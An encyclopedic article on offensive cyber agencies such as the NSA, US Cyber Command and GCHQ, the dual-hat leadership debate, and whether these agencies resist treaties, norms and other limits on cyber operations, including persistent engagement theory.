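# Offensive Cyber Agencies and Limits on Cyber Operations

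## Offensive cyber agencies and the limits they face

An offensive cyber agency is a military command or intelligence service whose mission includes breaking into foreign computer networks to spy, disrupt or destroy. The United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and China all run at least one, and most run several. These agencies face limits from treaties, voluntary norms, interpretations of international law, procedures for disclosing software flaws, domestic approval requirements, and bargains between rival governments. They also advise the governments that write those rules, and often only they know in detail what a government would give up by accepting one. How much this has mattered is disputed. The agencies may have shaped their states' positions on limits, or they may mostly have carried out what presidents and ministers wanted anyway. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence,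 because some strategists have proposed sabotaging rival states' most advanced AI projects, and these agencies would do much of that work.

### The organizations

The two main American bodies share a chief and a headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. President Truman created one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), in 1952. Its two missions are to collect signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from foreign communications and computer networks, and to protect the U.S. government's most sensitive systems. Its current director, General Joshua Rudd, described these missions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, his written answers to senators in January 2026. Congress recently expanded the protective work through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which directs the NSA to write guidance on defending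 AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The NSA's budget is secret, but documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden put it at $10.8 billion for fiscal 2013, a figure now long out of date. Grumaz (2026), in *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital*, gives an unofficial estimate of more than 30,000 military and civilian staff. Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) reports that the agency has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Donald Trump returned to office.

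The NSA's best-known hackers worked in a unit called Tailored Access Operations. According to Grumaz, the unit dates from 1997, lost its name in 2016 when the NSA spread its specialists among other offices, and is now coming back. The revival is part of a reorganization of the NSA around five missions: AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, places the unit under the director for global intelligence, so at least on the organization chart, the hackers will report to officials who want to collect information from networks.

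US Cyber Command is the military counterpart. The secretary of defense ordered its creation in 2009, and in May 2018 it became a unified combatant command, the top tier of the American military structure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). That month, its operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, reached full capacity with 133 teams and more than 6,200 people. Some teams attack on behalf of regional commanders, some track and block foreign hackers, and others only guard the Pentagon's networks.

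The published budget figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Pentagon requested $15.1 billion for all its cyberspace activities in fiscal 2026, according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*, and that total mixes defense with offense. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* lists much smaller amounts for the command itself, including roughly $73 million for digital operations and $314 million for operations and maintenance at its headquarters. The command's request for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026) in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

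The Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1947, also conducts hacking operations. Its particular strengths are human agents, who can carry a device into a building that has no outside connection, and covert action, in which the government conceals its role. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, showing that the agency had built its own arsenal alongside the NSA's.

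Other governments divide the work differently, and most publish less.

| Country | Body | Founded | Main cyber role | Public size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | 1919, under another name | Signals intelligence and cyber defense | About 7,000 staff in the early 2020s; budget shared in one published sum with MI5 and MI6 |
| Britain | National Cyber Force | 2020 | Disruptive operations, run jointly by GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence | Press reports of a goal of about 3,000 people by 2030 |
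| Israel | Unit 8200 | 1952 | Military signals intelligence and offensive operations | No official figure; press estimates start at about 5,000 |
| Russia | GRU (military intelligence) | 1918 | Espionage and the best-documented Russian sabotage | Secret |
| Russia | FSB (domestic security) | 1995 | Surveillance at home, hacking abroad | Secret |
| Russia | SVR (foreign intelligence) | 1991 | Long, quiet espionage | Secret |
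| China | Ministry of State Security | 1983 | Espionage, partly through private contractors | Secret |
| China | Cyberspace Force | 2024, from the breakup of the Strategic Support Force | Military network operations | Secret |

Only the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain publish testimony, budget papers and legal texts in any quantity. Outsiders know about the Russian and Chinese services largely from indictments and security company reports, which describe break-ins in detail but contain almost nothing about how an agency argues its case inside its own government.

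### From a flaw to an effect

A break-in starts with a weakness. The most prized kind is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed, but an insecure setting or an employee who trusts the wrong person is often enough. The intruder uses the weakness to gain access to the network, typically by installing a small hidden program that waits for instructions. The intruder then moves sideways through the network, stealing passwords to reach the machines that matter. General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, cited figures on the speed of this movement from the security company CrowdStrike at a conference in October 2026. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) reports that, by those figures, moving through a system took hours in 2018 and an average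 of 29 minutes in 2025.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 went through the whole sequence. Hackers from the GRU (US prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020 over this and other operations) emailed Office documents to employees of Ukrainian electricity companies. They exploited a human weakness, since anyone who opened the document and agreed to run its embedded code installed the hackers' malware. For at least six months the hackers collected passwords, studied how the companies ran their substations, and found a remote login that led from the office network into the control network. A defender who caught them at this point would have seen only espionage. On 23 December they logged in as operators and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also corrupted the devices that relay commands to substations and wiped computers, so crews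 had to drive out and restore power by hand.

The same access to a network generally allows both espionage and sabotage. The GRU used the same passwords to watch the grid and to switch it off. Someone with an administrator's rights can copy a database or delete it, and only the last command differs. Sabotage usually requires more study of the target, particularly when the aim is to break machinery, but that study is itself espionage. In early 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had kept footholds in some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage, based largely on its choice of targets, which had little intelligence value.

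Once a defender discovers an intruder's access, it is no longer useful for either purpose. The defender removes the malware, changes the passwords and closes the entry point. If the defender publishes the technical traces, other victims can search for the same intruder, and if the intruder used a zero-day, the software's maker can send a fix to every customer. An attack tends to lead to discovery, since people investigate events such as blackouts. Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee that wearing away an opponent's footholds "removes technical options" and leaves its leaders less confident that their cyber weapons will be available when they want them. He was explaining persistent engagement, Cyber Command's doctrine of contesting adversaries continuously, but American footholds abroad are just as easily lost.

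So spies and saboteurs compete for the same asset. American officers call the choice between them a "gain/loss" decision, in which they weigh what an attack would achieve against the intelligence they would lose afterward. In its question to Rudd, the committee assumed that this loss is real, saying that Cyber Command "often" gains access to targets from the NSA for military purposes in a way that negates its value for national intelligence. Rudd did not dispute this and answered, as a nominee could be expected to, that the process for such decisions should be rigorous.

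### Five kinds of limit

Treaties and norms put targets or methods off limits for every state that accepts them. Cyber norms are weaker than treaties because they are voluntary standards without legal force. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure that serves another country's public. An agency that followed this norm in peacetime would not attack power grids or water systems, and would have much less reason to plant footholds in them in advance.

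Interpretations of international law can restrict more cyber operations without a new treaty. Governments disagree about whether entering another country's network without consent violates its sovereignty even if the intrusion causes no damage. If a government's lawyers conclude that it does, its agency could lose the legal basis for routine intrusions as well as attacks.

Rules on disclosing software flaws apply at the start of an operation. In the United States, several departments decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to tell a software maker about a newly found flaw or keep it for use. If they disclose it, the agency can no longer use that flaw to break into any system that installs the fix.

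Approval procedures determine who must consent before an operation goes ahead. They slow an agency down and limit its discretion. The agency may lose access to a target while departments argue, and another department may oppose the operation altogether. NSPM-13, a classified presidential memorandum from 2018, loosened the American procedure by letting the president delegate some approvals to the secretary of defense.

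Limits agreed between two states are narrower but can restrict an agency's main work. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Such an agreement bars an agency from pursuing certain purposes or targets in the country it watches most closely.

International limits mostly target cyber effects operations, which are meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy, and leave espionage alone because hardly any government wants to give it up. But a foothold in a network looks much the same whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. A state that finds one in its power grid cannot confirm that the intruder only meant to spy, so a promise not to commit sabotage is hard to verify unless it also covers access. Agencies therefore have reason to worry about a limit even when its text exempts espionage.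 Disclosure and approval rules mostly avoid this problem because a government is checking its own staff.

### The dual hat

Since Cyber Command began work in 2010, its commander has also headed the NSA, an arrangement that officials call the dual hat. It has lasted sixteen years, but according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, it was meant to be temporary, letting the new command draw on the NSA's people, infrastructure and expertise as it matured.

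The best-known advice to stop having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command came in December 2013, from a review group that President Obama had appointed after Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. To separate intelligence collection more clearly from combat, the group recommended that different people hold the two posts and that a civilian be eligible to run the NSA. Obama did not take the advice, and the White House announced a few days before the report came out that one person would continue to hold both posts.

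Two objections have persisted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026) reports that critics consider the job too big for one person and worry that Cyber Command's operations will inadvertently expose the NSA's tools and sources. The second objection is an instance of the gain/loss problem, because critics fear that an officer who commands troops will too readily sacrifice the NSA's access.

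Successive commanders have answered that one person is better placed to make that trade than two people negotiating over it. Nakasone told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2023 that separate organizations under separate leaders would make success "more costly and less decisive." He quoted a finding of "substantial benefits" in the existing structure from a review led by Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The review was not public, so the public could not check the quotation. Matishak reports in *One leader for Cyber Command, NSA has 'substantial benefits,' report says* that Dunford's team leaned heavily toward keeping the posts together but made no recommendation. Nakasone, one of Cyber Command's architects, had given the team his views.

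Rudd's written answers of January 2026 went somewhat further than Matishak's account, saying that the review "affirmed" the arrangement as being in the nation's best interest. Rudd argued that having one leader is faster, because two would have to negotiate questions that one now decides. On gain/loss, he wrote that the point was for a single accountable person to make an informed decision about risk, not "one organization winning an argument over the other." IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence* reports that he also warned the Senate Intelligence Committee that intelligence priorities and cyber operations could drift apart without unified leadership. He promised to keep the arrangement under review.

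Both men were defending a post they held or were about to hold, which is a reason to discount their testimony a little. That does not mean the dual hat strengthens opposition to limits. The senators' questions mention objections that Cyber Command operations would endanger intelligence collection, so the spying side sometimes restrains sabotage. With two separate chiefs, a president might hear that disagreement in the White House. A single chief can settle much of it himself, before anyone outside the two organizations has to choose.

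Trump came close to ending the dual-hat arrangement in the last days of his first term, but military leaders resisted. The idea returned during the transition to his second term. Officials dropped it in 2025 after concluding that a split would take too much time and money, The Record reports. Congress had already barred a split until Cyber Command could operate on its own. In December 2025 it also banned the use of Pentagon funds to reduce the commander's responsibilities, authorities or oversight, which in effect preserves the dual hat, according to The Record. *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a separate proposal for a new military service, the Cyber Force, failed in a Senate committee in June 2026. That proposal mainly concerned who would recruit and train cyber troops, and would not by itself have split the two jobs.

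The post had been without a permanent holder since April 2025, when Trump fired General Timothy Haugh without giving a reason. The Senate confirmed Rudd to both jobs on 10 March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, according to Reuters' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*. He still holds both as of autumn 2026.

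## Whether these agencies act as a lobby against limits

A lobby here means an organization that presses its own government to reject or weaken a limit because the limit would hurt the organization. Generals Rudd and Nakasone did something similar when they defended the dual hat, but they were arguing about who should run American hacking, not what the hackers may do abroad. Some scholars expect agencies to fight limits on the work itself, since most limits would reduce their access, money or freedom. Others doubt that spies, military hackers and network defenders agree enough to lobby for anything.

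### How an agency could resist a limit

*Foreign intelligence in the digital age* (Broeders, Boeke and Georgieva, 2019) describes intelligence agencies as reluctant to release evidence of a rival's hacking, because doing so could reveal their own implants or access in foreign networks, which they would then soon lose. The paper draws on a workshop in The Hague with 15 experts, about half of them current or former members of foreign intelligence agencies. An agency that hesitates to risk its access for a public accusation will probably object more strongly to a treaty that bans such access.

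Budgets give agencies another reason to resist limits. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, draws on the classic claim of organization theory that organizations seek resources, autonomy and control. In his essay for Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* (2020), he compares persistent engagement to strategic bombing, the doctrine by which American airmen claimed they could win wars without the other services. Bombing often disappointed, but the doctrine served the Air Force well in its early years of independence. Lindsay thinks persistent engagement does the same for Cyber Command by giving it its own mission below the threshold of war. If he is right, a ban on peacetime operations in foreign networks would undercut much of the command's case for money and rank. The budgets at stake are large, and Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained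 foreign policy, notes that the Pentagon gets most of the federal government's cyber resources.

Officers' careers also depend on the mission. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, Rebecca Slayton (2021) traced how the American armed services came to treat attacking networks and hunting intruders as warfighting, which brings prestige and promotion. They were much slower to extend that status to patching software and managing passwords. The Air Force's communications command, which did much of this lower-status work, shrank from more than 54,000 people in 1989 to fewer than 8,000 a year later, when the Air Force put most of them under the units they served. Slayton did not study what officers think about treaties, but an officer who rose by pursuing foreign hackers has a personal stake in continuing to do so. The people who do maintenance work have the least to lose from limits on offense, and they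 have tended to have less standing.

Secrecy also gives an agency an advantage in argument. Suppose a foreign ministry proposes that states stop planting footholds in one another's power grids. Unlike most diplomats, the agency knows how many such footholds it has and which war plans depend on them. If it tells the president that the ban would give up too much, the ministry has no good way to check. The agency can make its case without lying, by choosing which examples to present. It would also be a main source of evidence on whether other countries were obeying the ban, so a warning that cheating would go unnoticed is partly a prediction about how well the agency itself would detect it.

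Agencies also take part in the meetings where governments settle these questions. In CyberScoop's April 2018 report *Command and control*, Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, described how the US government handled disagreements between Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies. Officials had to consult the leaders of each organization, but the same officer led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Rosenbach called the process circular and "certainly slanted," and said that the intelligence side usually won.

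The agencies also have allies in Congress. CyberScoop reported that in early 2018 aides to both armed services committees were meeting with government working groups to ease the dispute between the military and the intelligence agencies. Cyber Command's representatives complained to the aides that a reluctant bureaucracy was holding the command back. The staff of Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, also hosted congressional staffers and military academics for a meeting of nearly eight hours, and Rogers used the results to prepare for a hearing. This was fairly ordinary lobbying, but the command's complaint was about other American agencies, and CyberScoop did not report that anyone was trying to stop an international agreement.

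### Precedents and silence

An agency might also change the rules without arguing for anything, by acting in ways that other states come to tolerate. Ilina Georgieva (2019) makes this case in *The unexpected norm-setters*, using the example of an NSA tool called Territorial Dispute, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. NSA operators ran the tool on computers they had broken into, to see whether other hackers were already there. It searched for 45 kinds of malware. Researchers in Budapest later identified 23 of them and linked several to other states. When the tool found a match, the operator had instructions to gather more information, ask a supervisor or pull out.

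Georgieva says a norm requires a group of actors, a regular behavior, a shared belief that the behavior is proper, and an expectation that others will act the same way. She finds all four here, because the NSA assumed other spies would be present and had a routine for avoiding confrontation with them. She infers that intelligence agencies share a norm permitting them to break into networks to spy, whatever their governments say about responsible behavior. She adds that secrecy lets the agencies choose targets and build tools without necessarily going through their foreign ministries.

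Dave Aitel, a security researcher who once worked at the NSA, published a harsh review of the article, *Unexpected Norms Setters* (2019). He wrote that Territorial Dispute was only a short detection script, "the simplest and dumbest anti-virus of all time." Georgieva never states plainly what norm it implies, and no public evidence shows that any other agency used something similar. Aitel also offered a simpler explanation for the NSA's caution. Hackers who find a rival on a machine leave because the rival might study their tools, and they would leave even if no norm existed.

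Aitel is right about the evidence. Georgieva acknowledges that the forensic record covers only the NSA, and one agency's instructions cannot show what the others consider proper. Her broader claim that conduct shapes rules has better support. After Edward Snowden's leaks, many Western governments began rewriting their surveillance laws, and Broeders and colleagues report that the new laws often codified the practices the leaks had exposed. But Georgieva notes that secret practice cannot create customary international law, so an operation has to become public before it can count toward it. Setting a precedent also differs from lobbying, because an agency that carries out a president's order may set one without trying to change anybody's position.

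Diplomats have largely left this field to the agencies. Dennis Broeders, a Leiden University professor who advised the Dutch delegation at United Nations cyber talks, points out in *Addressing the elephant in the room* (2023) that the consensus reports from those talks never mention espionage, and that diplomats often exclude it explicitly. Yet intelligence agencies often conduct the operations that worry the diplomats. He writes that agencies tend to favor their own access to information and resist limits.

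But Broeders attributes the silence partly to power politics. Large states benefit from vague rules, and smaller states go along with them, perhaps against their own interests. The silence clearly helps the agencies, but that does not show they caused it. In *Shades of Grey*, Broeders and Kavanagh (2023) offer two explanations that fit either view: states have generally understood intelligence gathering to be permissible, and outsiders cannot see everything the agencies do. Broeders and Kavanagh call both the silence and the secrecy intentional, and they attribute the restraints that individual countries have adopted more to public anger over leaks than to foresight.

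Broeders also gives an example of a government that did discuss intelligence in public when it saw a national interest in doing so. When Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets on a large scale, the Obama administration declared that spying for commercial advantage was illegitimate but spying for political purposes was not.

### Spies, soldiers and defenders

One argument against calling the agencies a lobby is that they often oppose each other. Spies want to stay in a network quietly for years, while military commands want to affect an enemy, often soon. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) describes an entrenched cultural divide between military operations and intelligence collection, even though the legal basis for such a sharp line is debatable. Senator Mike Rounds, who then chaired the armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that intelligence operators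 want to stay deep in a network undiscovered, while a military force has to show itself occasionally to deter anyone. Representative Jim Langevin complained that the intelligence agencies could be overprotective of their capabilities and slow things down. One government analyst said that the NSA had expected to be in charge of Cyber Command and now feared it had swallowed "a massive tapeworm." The CIA also had reservations about the military's growing cyber powers.

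The dispute has continued since those officials left their posts. In ThreatBeat's *Splitting Commands, Balancing Missions*, the defense reporter Mark Pomerleau describes the same gain/loss dispute over infrastructure built for intelligence missions.

These differences affect which limits each organization has reason to oppose. A ban on sabotage but not espionage would restrict the NSA's collectors relatively little, and might even spare them the loss of access that follows an attack. Cyber Command, however, would lose part of its reason to exist. Experts at the Hague workshop also distinguished sabotage from espionage. They classed many well-known operations as sabotage and judged them contested, and some wanted to forbid intelligence services from conducting sabotage. Because the workshop was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any of those experts had been spies.

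Even military officers have not always favored offense, contrary to what organization theory predicts. In Cyber Command's early years, many senior officers sounded skeptical about offense in public, apparently because the habits of signals intelligence and the nuclear forces still shaped the new organization. Lindsay notes that breaking into networks was controversial inside the NSA at first, since the agency had traditionally intercepted signals passively.

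The two organizations also have different interests in how people classify their work. Lindsay writes that most Cyber Command staff would insist that they conduct military operations, because covert action falls outside the military's legal authority. Robert Chesney and Max Smeets, introducing the same roundtable, explain that if cyber conflict is a continuation of spying, states have already set its rules through practice and have less need of new norms, whereas the case for negotiating is stronger if it is something else. The label that suits Cyber Command therefore helps the case for new norms, which counts against the view that the command is part of a united opposition to them.

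The NSA and GCHQ also have to defend networks, and a flaw that lets their hackers into a foreign system may also expose systems at home. The NSA has sometimes wanted to disclose flaws for that reason. Slayton's history suggests that the defensive side has limited power to restrain the offensive side, at least in the American military, where routine network protection has had less prestige than fighting an adversary.

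How much these divisions matter depends partly on how a country organizes its military and intelligence units. Liebetrau (2023), in *Organizing cyber capability across military and intelligence entities*, found that the Netherlands, France and Norway arrange these units differently. Merging them can reduce duplicated work and help them share knowledge, but it can also draw them into new missions. A finding about two American organizations that share a chief may not apply in a country that keeps its military and intelligence units separate.

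The political leaders who oversee the agencies may want a freer hand for their own reasons. In 2018 members of Congress pressed the Trump administration to retaliate for foreign hacking, and Defense Secretary James Mattis urged the White House to give Cyber Command more flexibility. Other governments have since moved in a similar direction. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* cites Japan, which in 2025 adopted laws allowing its authorities to disrupt hostile infrastructure pre-emptively in some circumstances. Japan's cyber forces had been almost entirely defensive, so a powerful hacking agency is unlikely to explain the change. Ministers can adopt such a policy because they fear Chinese or Russian intrusions.

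### Three tests of influence

A government may reject a limit because its agencies persuaded it to or because it already disliked the limit. Comparing the agency's position with those of other departments is the first step in distinguishing the two. If the foreign ministry and the president already opposed the limit, the agency's opposition is weak evidence of its power.

The next question is whether the outcome moved toward the agency's position. Answering it requires a record of what was proposed before the agency intervened, such as an early draft or another department's proposal. An agency may also make sweeping demands and win only a small concession, which is weaker influence than a veto.

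The hardest question is whether the outcome would probably have been different without the agency, because nobody can rerun a negotiation. Comparisons can help. If the same agency gets different results under two presidents, that suggests the presidents made the difference. Comparing similar countries that differ mainly in the strength of their agencies can help show how much the agencies matter. If an agency changes its position and its government's policy follows, that is better evidence of its influence than any single meeting.

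The 2015 promise between Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets to help their countries' companies shows why the first test is useful. The United States said it did not do this, so the ban threatened little of the NSA's declared work. The NSA's acceptance of the ban would not show that it would accept one that restricted more of its work.

Rosenbach's account is more informative. He said that during the Obama administration the intelligence agencies often objected to Cyber Command's plans because they feared losing intelligence, and that they usually won. If he is right, the agencies disagreed with the Pentagon, got their way, and probably stopped some operations. That would satisfy all three tests, but a lobby against limits would be expected to produce more military operations, not fewer. Intelligence agencies may care more about protecting their access than about keeping the freedom to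 attack, and may oppose anything that threatens that access, including their own military's operations.

A British case comes closer to open resistance. The National Cyber Force publicly committed in 2023 to precise, accountable and calibrated operations. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter by one of the force's officials, identified only as DW, who suggests that Britain should reconsider some of its operating principles before they become too constraining in the 2030s. Serving officials rarely argue in public for loosening a limit. However, the volume carries a disclaimer that such contributions do not represent government policy, so the chapter is not evidence of the force's position or influence.

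### How secrecy biases the evidence

The documents that would settle these tests are mostly classified, and the facts that do become public make agencies look weaker than they are, because an agency's most complete victories may leave no trace. If it objects while a proposal is still in draft, the public may never learn that the proposal existed, and officials who expect an objection may not write the draft.

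Other distortions make the agencies look stronger than they are. Officials tend to talk to reporters about the fights they lost or still hope to win. Rosenbach had worked for the Pentagon, and his account that spies usually prevailed supported the Pentagon's case for giving Cyber Command more freedom. A president who dislikes a treaty may also find it convenient to cite the agencies' classified objections, which outsiders cannot examine.

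Much of the expertise comes from inside or near the agencies. MacColl and colleagues say there is almost no primary evidence about British operations, and note that some of the American scholars who dominate the field have ties to the bodies that conduct cyber operations. The National Cyber Force paid for the volume by MacColl and colleagues. Michael Warner, who argued in the 2020 roundtable that strategic cyber conflict is more than an intelligence contest, is Cyber Command's historian. He wrote in a personal capacity and may well be right, but his conclusion also suits a military command.

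Government review further limits what reaches the public record. Schoka (2019) disclosed in *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace* that he had to submit the article to three organizations, including Cyber Command, before he could publish it. The reviewers did not suppress its call to end the dual hat, but they would have had to remove any classified details, which readers often need to judge whether an agency's objection was sound.

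Leaks have made secrecy harder to keep, and Duroy argues in *The Intelligence Community as a Normative Actor* that international law is becoming more relevant to intelligence agencies as a result. But the leaks and testimony that reveal how agencies argue inside their own governments are overwhelmingly American. Outsiders rarely know whether Russia's GRU or China's Ministry of State Security even disagreed with their countries' diplomats.

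## Persistent engagement and the strategic case against limits

A government might refuse limits on hacking even without pressure from its cyber agencies. It may doubt that it could catch a rival cheating, or expect to fall behind if it holds back while others don't. If those reasons are sound, agencies that oppose limits are mostly agreeing with a conclusion their governments would have reached anyway. But several of the Americans who developed these arguments worked for Cyber Command or advised it, so the strategic case is not entirely independent of the agencies.

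### The verification problem

Arms control treaties usually limit objects that inspectors can find and count, such as missiles. Hacking tools are hard to limit this way, partly because many are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and hostile uses. A company that hires testers to break into its own network expects them to use much the same scanners and password-cracking programs as a foreign intelligence service would. A treaty that banned those programs would hurt defenders too.

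Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, described further obstacles. Governments cannot compare their strength by counting cyber weapons, because anyone with a program can copy it and many tools work against only one system. The skill of a rival's hackers is easier to judge, but a treaty cannot easily cap skill, and much of it lies outside government. Hackers can also change their methods with little or no warning, whereas new nuclear weapons took years to develop, often in view of the other side, which gave governments time to adjust their agreements.

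Because programmers can write malware almost anywhere, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn where those networks were weak. A state also cannot prove the size of its cyber arsenal without losing it. Inspectors can count a missile without making it less deadly, but a state that showed them its zero-days, or listed its footholds in a rival's power grid, would soon lose them.

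During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile sites by satellite. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the equivalent today would be to hack the other side's networks. Satellites do not disturb the sites they monitor, but a state that finds a foreign intruder in a military network cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance with a treaty, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack. If it assumes the worst, the monitoring could start the crisis that the treaty was meant to prevent.

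A state that catches a violation must still work out who was responsible and persuade the other treaty members, some of which cannot check the evidence themselves. The violation may be old by then, and a fitting punishment is hard to design when only data was damaged. Borghard and Lonergan accept that attribution has improved and favor confidence-building measures, which fall short of arms control but help rivals communicate.

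The strategic case against limits is strong when the limits cover what states possess and weaker when they cover what states do. Checking compliance with a ban on blacking out cities would not require an inventory of weapons, because the victims would notice a violation. Governments sometimes accept bans they cannot verify, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits a whole class of weapons without any inspection system. The Soviet Union then violated the convention on a huge scale, which shows why governments hesitate to accept such bans. Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks suggests that a ban on footholds in infrastructure would be harder to police than a ban on blackouts.

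Both authors were research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. By the time they published *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* later in 2018, Lonergan was also an Army officer assigned to Cyber Command. These affiliations matter little here, because anyone can follow the reasoning without secret information, and it applies to Russia and China as much as to the United States. The verification problem is therefore good evidence that states would resist some limits whatever their agencies wanted.

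### The logic of persistent engagement

Cyber Command argued that holding back is itself dangerous, and set out persistent engagement in a 2018 vision document. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett later turned the idea into a general theory in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022).

The theorists begin with the structure of computer networks, which connect nearly everyone and hold much of a modern state's wealth and secrets. *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, Perkovich's (2022) review of the book, summarizes their argument that the internet as a whole is hard to crash but contains billions of individual addresses that intruders can attack cheaply. Somebody is always able and willing to break in somewhere, a condition the theorists call constant contact.

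If contact is constant, a state cannot make itself secure by waiting. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* contrasts this with nuclear strategy, in which security comes from not acting and from threatening a guaranteed response. Such threats do not stop the theft of emails or blueprints, because nobody believes that a government would go to war over them. A state instead has to take the initiative, finding its own weaknesses before its rivals use them and exploiting its rivals' weaknesses before they fix them.

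The gains accumulate. One stolen aircraft design does not change the balance of power, but years of such thefts might, without ever justifying a war. The book's term for each gain is a "cyber fait accompli," a limited gain that one state takes at another's expense. Perkovich's examples include North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and the American and Israeli destruction of Iranian centrifuges.

Cyber Command concluded that it should operate "seamlessly, globally, and continuously," as close as possible to the adversary's own operations. It might, for example, break into a server that Russian hackers plan to use for attacks, study their tools, and disable the server before they can use it. Under earlier rules, an operation like that needed long consultation among departments and often the president's approval.

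The theory also includes an account of limits. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) use "agreed competition" to mean everything states do to one another in cyberspace short of armed attack or its equivalent. States seem to have tacitly accepted that they will compete hard but avoid war. Few other rules exist yet, and Fischerkeller and Harknett expect more to emerge from how states behave.

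They call that process tacit bargaining, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. He observed in 1960 that enemies who distrust each other can still settle on limits if each behaves in a recognizable pattern and watches what the other refrains from doing. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) considered explicit bargaining through conferences and treaties "poorly suited" to cyber competition below the level of war. They cited the 2015 promise between Obama and Xi on trade secrets, after which, they wrote, hackers based in China apparently kept stealing from American companies.

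That example supports less than Fischerkeller and Harknett claim. A government that breaks an explicit promise because stolen secrets are valuable has the same reason to ignore a tacit understanding, and the victim can at least cite an explicit promise. Fischerkeller and Harknett still saw a use for formal agreements about armed conflict, and they thought some tacit understandings might eventually become treaties. Until then, however, the people who conduct operations would make many of the rules.

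### An example: stealing money without corrupting it

North Korea hacks banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to get around sanctions. Fischerkeller and Harknett use this campaign to show how a rule could form. The United States tries to disrupt the thefts, and North Korea keeps looking for new ways to steal. Both governments treat this contest as normal. But on the public evidence, neither has tried to manipulate a currency, which could undermine the global financial system. Fischerkeller and Harknett interpret this as a tacit agreement that the competition can include theft but not currency manipulation.

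The bargaining would work through repetition. North Korea steals, and the United States interferes with the theft but leaves the integrity of the currency alone. North Korea sees where the Americans stopped and observes the same limit. After enough rounds, each side expects the other to respect the boundary, and other states may adopt it too.

The same behavior could occur without bargaining, though. North Korea wants the money it steals to keep its value, and it may also lack the means to corrupt a major currency. The United States gains too much from the financial system to want to damage it. A more convincing case would be one in which a state wanted to cross a line, could have, and held back because of its rival's behavior.

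The theory is also unclear about what an operation communicates. In 2018, Fischerkeller and Harknett expected persistent engagement to clarify which behavior was acceptable. In April 2019, replying to the cyber scholar Max Smeets, they wrote that American counter-operations should be understood simply as moves in the competition, not as declarations that the other side had done something unacceptable. If so, a North Korean officer whose servers stop working cannot tell whether the United States considers his unit's behavior unacceptable or is simply competing.

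Fischerkeller and Harknett recognize part of this problem, and say that the leading states need to deliberately clarify where competition ends and armed attack begins. They also accept that a state that keeps losing might turn to war, and that the stronger side should therefore restrain itself. That would be a limit, but only the stronger side would decide when it applied. A reply in Lawfare accepts the value of tacit bargaining but disputes that there is an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. Governments also respond to hacking with sanctions and indictments, so a rival trying to interpret American signals has to look at much more than cyber operations.

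### The authors and their posts

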